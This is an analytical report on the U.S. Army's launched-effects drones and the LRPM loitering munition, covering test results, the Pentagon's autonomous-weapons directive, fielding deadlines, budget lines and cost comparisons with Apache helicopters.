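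When Anduril's drone hit a mock-up of a missile system in 2024, the company rightly counted the hit as a success because the mock-up was the target. In war, an enemy would set out mock-ups as decoys to make the attacker waste drones on them. Testing drones against decoys would require a different trial, one that mixes real launchers with fakes and measures how often the drone avoids the fakes.

The same goes for mistaken identity. If software recognized 95% of missile launchers and wrongly flagged 1% of other vehicles, then in an area with two launchers and 300 trucks and cars, it would flag about two launchers and three other vehicles, so most of its alerts would be wrong. The LRPM that "independently identified" its target at PC-C6 showed that it could recognize a target that was there. Working out its error rate would require knowing how many other vehicles it looked at and rejected.

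The trial results above come from the Army, Anduril and journalists who reported on them. An assessment with numbers from the Pentagon's independent testing office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), would be stronger evidence than all of these. One of DOT&E's duties is to assess whether the autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons it oversees have passed realistic tests, including tests against what an enemy might do.

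### What "semi-autonomous" permits

The U.S. Department of Defense sets out its rules for such weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive classifies weapons by the operator's role, not by how advanced the software is. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. This definition has barely changed since 2012, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023). A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has selected, though it may track and home in on them unaided, as many guided missiles do.

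The Congressional Research Service (2026) uses "human in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons and "human on the loop" for supervised autonomous ones, so Ames's description of the LRPM as "semi-autonomous (optionally human-on-the-loop)" mixes the two categories. People often confuse these terms, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out.

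Ames may mean that a person always selects the target, and that supervising the flight afterwards is optional. The LRPM would then be semi-autonomous throughout and exempt from the directive's special review. Ames may instead mean that the LRPM has a mode in which it selects targets itself while a person watches. Three senior Pentagon officials would then have to approve it before formal development, and three would have to approve it again before the Army fielded it.

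Human supervision would not exempt the LRPM from this review. The directive exempts supervised autonomous weapons only when they defend bases, crewed platforms, or deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, and the LRPM is for attacking distant targets. Outsiders can't check whether a review took place because Pentagon officials have repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons are reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

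Even if a person always selects the target, a slow drone's software may have to find it again, because the target can move during the flight. A launcher that drives off at 30 km/h could be anywhere in an area of about 20 square kilometers after five minutes, and of nearly 2,000 after a 50-minute flight. Unless a scout keeps watching the launcher, the LRPM has to pick it out again from whatever else is there. "Independently identified" could describe this process, in which the software makes the final identification of a target that a person chose before launch.

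The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every strike. A commander can exercise that judgment before launch by limiting the kind of target, the area and the time. If a weapon can't complete an attack within those limits, it must break off or seek further input from an operator. An LRPM that has lost its data link can't reach an operator, so it must break off if it can't complete the attack within its limits. If it can, the directive's general policy leaves room for it to continue.

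The directive does not cover unarmed drones, so the scouts at PC-C6 needed no approval under it, even though an LRPM struck what they had found. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include any software that selects targets and directs weapons at them. This makes sense for a wolfpack, because an error in an unarmed drone may cause another weapon to kill the wrong people.

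These rules could soon change, because President Trump ordered the Pentagon on June 5, 2026, to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement as of early December, so the January 2023 version still seems to be in force.

### Should they strike without case-by-case approval?

The best argument for letting an LRPM attack without a person's approval is that an enemy can jam the data link. If the weapon must wait for approval, an enemy can stop the attack by blocking the message, and is most likely to succeed near the air defenses that the Army wants to destroy. *Defining Autonomy* calls dependence on a continuous link the "one critical weakness" of today's uncrewed systems. It urges the Army and the other services to start experimenting now in their own exercises, because Russia is already learning from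 fully autonomous drones in Ukraine.

One operator directing seven drones can't study all seven video feeds with equal care, and may not exercise much judgment when giving an approval in two seconds under fire. Human Rights Watch, a critic of the policy, notes that the directive lists human error and faulty interaction between people and machines among the causes of failure.

In June 2026, Sen. Ruben Gallego warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rushed revision of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy would put American troops and allies at risk. In a letter quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he wrote that a change that weakened safeguards and disrupted reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm. Gallego (2026) also asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it cut testing short. The same month,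 Sen. Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep lethal force under human authority, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

A person's mistake usually affects one shot, but a fault in shared software can affect every drone in a wolfpack at once, and an enemy who finds the fault can exploit it until someone corrects it. A person who looks at the image before a strike may catch something the software missed, such as children standing next to the target. If the link is down, the Army can accept a missed target, just as it already accepts losing the drones when it calls them expendable.

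Much of this dispute depends on error rates. If the LRPM almost never mistook a truck for a launcher, even when an enemy was trying to fool it, there would be a strong case for letting it attack within a small area and a short time, especially against air defenses far from towns. The directive already sets the right test, which is whether a weapon works as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Nine launches without a published hit rate fall far short of that test. They give some support for letting an LRPM home in on a target a person has just chosen, but very little for letting it choose one itself.

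## Whether the drones are arriving in time, and at what cost

The Army plans to move the Apaches from its air cavalry squadrons, the helicopter units that specialize in scouting, to attack roles elsewhere. According to GAO, the squadrons would then rely on drones for deep reconnaissance. If the Apaches leave before the drones arrive, the squadrons will lack the means to do the reconnaissance they are still responsible for.

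After canceling FARA, the Army planned to fill this gap with both launched effects and FTUAS, a larger reusable drone that would take off vertically. *Future UAS Family*, a summary by HigherGov, a company that compiles federal budget data, describes an FTUAS system as six aircraft with six control stations. But the Army ended the FTUAS competition in June 2025. Its leaders told GAO that they still needed a drone for deep reconnaissance, electronic warfare and attack, but that commercial companies were developing drones faster than traditional defense contractors. The Army now plans to buy commercial aircraft for similar missions.

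The FTUAS development budget came to about $518 million for fiscal years 2019 through 2025, according to figures in HigherGov's *Future Tactical Unmanned Aircraft System (FTUAS)*. Some of that apparently paid for work on air-launched effects, so the Army did not lose all of it.

These plans may have changed, because officials told GAO that none was final and all depended on the fiscal 2026 budget.

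### Deadlines and deliveries

In April 2025 Hegseth ordered the Army to field ground- and air-launched effects "in every Division by the end of 2026" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2025). This deadline was about four years earlier than the Army had planned. Officials have since given several other dates.

| Published | Promise | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | All active-duty units by the end of fiscal 2026 | Roaten |
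| March 2026 | First air-launched effects in July 2026 | GAO |
| March 2026 | Production and delivery of launched effects to Army formations in 2026 | U.S. Army |
| May 2026 | Every division and Multi-Domain Task Force by the end of 2026 | Marino |
| July 2026 | Common launcher and controls in use as early as fiscal 2027, and LRPM fielding in fiscal 2027 | Ballew |

Fiscal 2026 ended on September 30, so the February goal was three months earlier than Hegseth's. By May the program office had returned to a deadline at the end of the calendar year and had added the task forces, which combine long-range missiles with cyber and electronic warfare.

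The Army seems to have missed the July date for air launch. It says it was still flight-testing drones on the Black Hawk in June, at the end of a 13-month integration effort. Ballew's article, dated July 24, reports experiments and refers to the time "when LE capability reaches the operational force", which suggests that units did not yet have it. Fiscal 2027 began on October 1, 2026, so "as early as FY27" is compatible with Hegseth's deadline only if the Army equipped its helicopters in the last three months of 2026. The LRPM could meet its own target as late as September 2027.

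The short-range drones are further along. The Army planned to start with two units, according to Defense Daily's *Army Selects AEVEX’s Atlas, Anduril’s Altius 600 For Launched Effects-Short Range Fielding*. In April 2026 the 101st Airborne Division became the first division to use Atlas at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana. Diallo (2026), in *101st ABN DIV (AA) first to employ Aevex Atlas technology at JRTC*, describes a set with a scout drone and an attack drone called Storm, so at least two armed aircraft, Storm and the LRPM, are on their way to divisions. After six days of training, one sergeant rated his proficiency at eight or nine out of ten.

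AEVEX's engineers were at the training center too, changing the system in response to what soldiers told them. "We're making changes and maturing the technology right now," a logistics analyst from the Army's drone office said. This is a sensible way to improve a new drone, but it means the first division to train with Atlas there had the manufacturer on hand, which a unit in combat might not have.

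As of early December 2026, the Army does not appear to have published how many launched effects it has delivered or which divisions have them. The public record shows one division training with Atlas and others taking part in trials, which is far short of every division, though the Army may be close to meeting the deadline without having announced it.

Officials may also mean different things by "fielded". A division with one trained platoon and a dozen Atlases would arguably satisfy the wording of Hegseth's order. Marino promises in the article "full operational capability", which in Pentagon usage means that units have all the equipment due to them and can operate and maintain it. The difference would matter quickly in a war, because a division that had 20 drones and lost two a day would have none after ten days.

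The Army's buying plans for the medium-range class suggest a slow build-up. Army Recognition's *U.S. Army launches Air Launched Effect drone from AH-64E Apache helicopter* cites a government notice that listed an expected prototype award in October 2026 and deliveries from 2027 through 2031. Defense Daily's *Army Plans October LRPM Prototype Award* reports a plan for 200 to 600 LRPM prototypes. Even 600, shared among about 20 divisions (counting the National Guard) over five years, would give each division six a year. The Army could order more once production begins, but those quantities are better suited to testing and equipping the first units than to a long campaign.

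### The choices behind the schedule

The Army put ground launch first because it is quicker. Helicopter launch requires making sure the aircraft can fly safely with a drone attached, and the Black Hawk work shows how long that can take even when the Army is hurrying. The risk is that a division meets the deadline with drones on trucks while its air cavalry squadron, which is losing its Apaches, still has nothing to launch from a helicopter. The squadron would then depend on another unit's drones, launched from the ground instead of from a helicopter that could carry them forward.

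For the short-range class, the Army bought drones that companies could already make. Brig. Gen. David Phillips, who ran the Army's aviation programs, told Defense Daily that Atlas and the Altius-600 were "production-ready". Marino describes flexible contracts that bypass much of the usual procurement process, and a fast-track route, approved in July 2025, that is supposed to deliver within two years. Drones delivered at the end of that period, in July 2027, would be on schedule for the fast track but too late for Hegseth's deadline.

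GAO's earlier work suggests that the Army was right to prefer finished products. GAO's *Future Vertical Lift Aircraft* (2023) found that the cost estimates for FLRAA and FTUAS only minimally met GAO's threshold for credibility. The Army planned to begin full development of FARA and FLRAA before demonstrating their critical technologies in realistic conditions, and it was developing the new FTUAS without first assessing its technology risks. GAO recommended that the Army assess those risks before awarding the next FTUAS contract. The recommendation was still open in November 2024, and the Army ended the FTUAS competition seven months later.

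The problem is common across the Pentagon. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of the 40 programs that entered a rapid development route between 2018 and 2025 had immature technology when they entered. That route is meant to produce results within five years, but some programs were finishing it without anything ready for use. FTUAS was on the same route. The July 2026 assessment has no separate entry for launched effects, and Marino describes a different route for them, so the findings suggest a risk but do not show that launched effects have the same problem.

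Buying an airframe that already flies deals with only part of the risk. The Atlas airframe may be ready for production, but the trials have not shown how well the launched-effects software works against an enemy. A division could receive the aircraft on time and then wait years for software that lets them scout well.

According to GAO's assessment, the Pentagon's major programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. Launched effects became a program in 2021, so even if the drones reached divisions in 2027, they would have taken half as long. Small drones should be quicker to develop than submarines, but a delay of a few months would not make this a slow program by Pentagon standards.

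The Army uses competition to protect itself against a bad choice. It planned to repeat its call for new launched effects at least every six months, according to Defense Daily's *Army Issues Solicitation Notice To ‘Rapidly Procure’ Launched Effects*, and it picked three suppliers at once for the long-range class. This approach helped in the short-range class, where the Army could proceed with two drones while Raytheon worked on Coyote's deficiencies. It has probably also saved time. In October 2024 Phillips told Defense News that money from the cancellation of FARA had brought the long-range effort forward by about a year, with a request for proposals likely between April and June 2026. The Army named its three suppliers in March, before that period began.

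Buying three types of long-range drone may burden units with three sets of spare parts and three maintenance courses, even if the drones share a launcher and controls. Dividing a small order among three companies also gives each less reason to build a large factory, and the Army would need large factories to replace its losses in a war.

The Army made the opposite choice for its armed drone, the LRPM. After debating whether to run it separately through its missile office, the Army decided in 2024 that the weapon fell within the medium-range class. Using the same Altius-700 airframe for scouting and striking avoids paying for two developments. But a fault in the airframe, or a production stoppage at Anduril, could ground both the scouts and the weapon meant to hit what they find. The merger was also incomplete, since Ames still places the LRPM under the Fires portfolio in 2026.

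### What the Army is spending

The Army's spending on launched effects is hard to determine because the Army has kept moving them between budget lines and combining them with other drones. The procurement figures below come from the Department of Defense's *Procurement Programs (P-1)* (2025) and the Department of War's *Procurement Programs (P-1)* (2026), the same department under its new name. The 2026 development figure comes from HigherGov's *UAS Launched Effects Agile Development*. The research figure is the sum of $13.9 million from HigherGov's *Unmanned Aerial Systems Launched Effects Advanced Technology Development* and $18.4 million from its *Unmanned Aerial Systems Launched Effects Applied Research*.

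| Fiscal year | Budget line | Amount ($ million) | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Future UAS Family, procurement | 57.9 | FTUAS and launched effects |
| 2025 | FTUAS, development | 127.9 | FTUAS and possibly some launched effects work |
| 2026 | Future UAS Family, procurement | 97.5 (118.5 requested) | Air-launched effects and a separate video sensor |
| 2026 | Launched effects, development | 172.9 requested | Launched effects and work moved from FTUAS |
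| 2026 | Launched effects, research | 32.3 requested | Technology for later drones |
| 2027 | Unmanned Aircraft Systems, procurement | 291.5 requested | Apparently several kinds of Army drone |

Congress had provided $143.2 million for the Future UAS Family in fiscal 2025, but the actual figure was $57.9 million. Over the same period, the line for small drones grew from $43.5 million to $190.9 million. The Army probably moved money to that line when it ended FTUAS, although the budget documents show only totals.

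The 2026 budget request included $80.4 million under the misleading name "Launched Effects Family". The money was for LASSO, an anti-tank drone that infantry soldiers carry, according to HigherGov's *Launched Effects Family*. Counting it would make the Army's spending on buying launched effects seem nearly twice as large.

The U.S. Army's *Army FY26 UPL Table* (2025), which lists what the Army would buy if Congress gave it money beyond its main budget request, includes $125 million under launched effects to develop alternative suppliers of long-range munitions. Breaking Defense's *How the Army could spend nearly $19 billion in RDT&E funding* (2026) lists launched effects among the programs that make up most of the Army's fiscal 2027 research request.

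In its 2027 request, the Army also asks for just one new Black Hawk, compared with 29 the year before. Black Hawks were the largest item in its plan for the $7.3 billion it freed in 2024, and those purchases were due to start in 2027. The Army may buy them later, but its spending now favors crewed helicopters less than that plan did.

### Are they cheap enough to lose?

None of these budget lines gives a quantity of launched effects, so there is no official unit price. The best available estimate comes from the medium-range notice, which projected total funding of $100 million to $200 million. If that money is for the 200 to 600 LRPM prototypes, each would cost between about $170,000 ($100 million for 600) and $1 million ($200 million for 200). The estimate is rough because the funding and prototype figures may describe different purchases, and prototypes usually cost more than production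 models.

For comparison, the Army bought 31 remanufactured Apaches in fiscal 2025 for $667.8 million, or about $21.5 million each, which is the price of 21 to 129 LRPMs. But each LRPM is used only once, while a helicopter normally comes back, so it is fairer to compare the losses expected on each mission.

Suppose a mission needs two scout drones and an LRPM, and each scout costs as much as the LRPM. If the Army loses all three, it loses $0.5 million to $3 million. An Apache could do the job instead, and the Army would lose $21.5 million if it didn't return. The expected losses are equal when the chance of losing the Apache is between 2.3% and 14%, depending on the drones' price. If both scouts return and the Army loses only the LRPM, the range falls to between 0.8% and 4.7%.

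So the drones are a bargain against modern air defenses if those defenses are as deadly to helicopters as the Army believes. Where a helicopter would almost certainly survive, scouting with three one-way drones costs more than scouting with the helicopter. The result also depends on the price of the Apache. The Army's seven Apaches for fiscal 2026 averaged almost $52 million each, and using that price would lower the first range to between 1% and 6%.

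This calculation leaves out the lives of the two people in an Apache, and many commanders would decide on that basis alone. An official from the drone office told Diallo that "pieces of metal can go in front of the line and get shot down". Cost still matters because it affects how many drones the Army can lose before it runs out.

In price, the LRPM looks more like a guided missile than a cheap drone. According to HigherGov's *Long Range Precision Munition*, the Army's LRPM budget line paid for 153 missiles in 2021, at an average of about $250,000 each, and 236 in 2022, at about $190,000. These were apparently Spike missiles, which the Army bought as a stopgap for the Apache. The Army accepts the cost of using a missile once, so it can accept losing LRPMs too. But commanders ration missiles, and they would have to ration LRPMs at up to $1 million each.

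The comparison also leaves out most costs beyond the drone itself. The Army has to pay for launchers, control equipment on each carrier, operators and their training, and the flying hours of any helicopter that carries the drones forward. Some drones will crash in training or fail in storage, and others will fly missions that find nothing. If only one mission in four found a target and the Army lost all three drones every time, the drones alone would cost $2 million to $12 million per target.

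The drones also need a network to carry their reports. At PC-C6 they used Next Generation Command and Control, the Army's new system for sharing data among its headquarters and units. The head of the formation responsible for fielding it said in October that the timeline depended on available resources (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*). Some divisions may therefore get their drones before the network meant to connect the drones to a headquarters.
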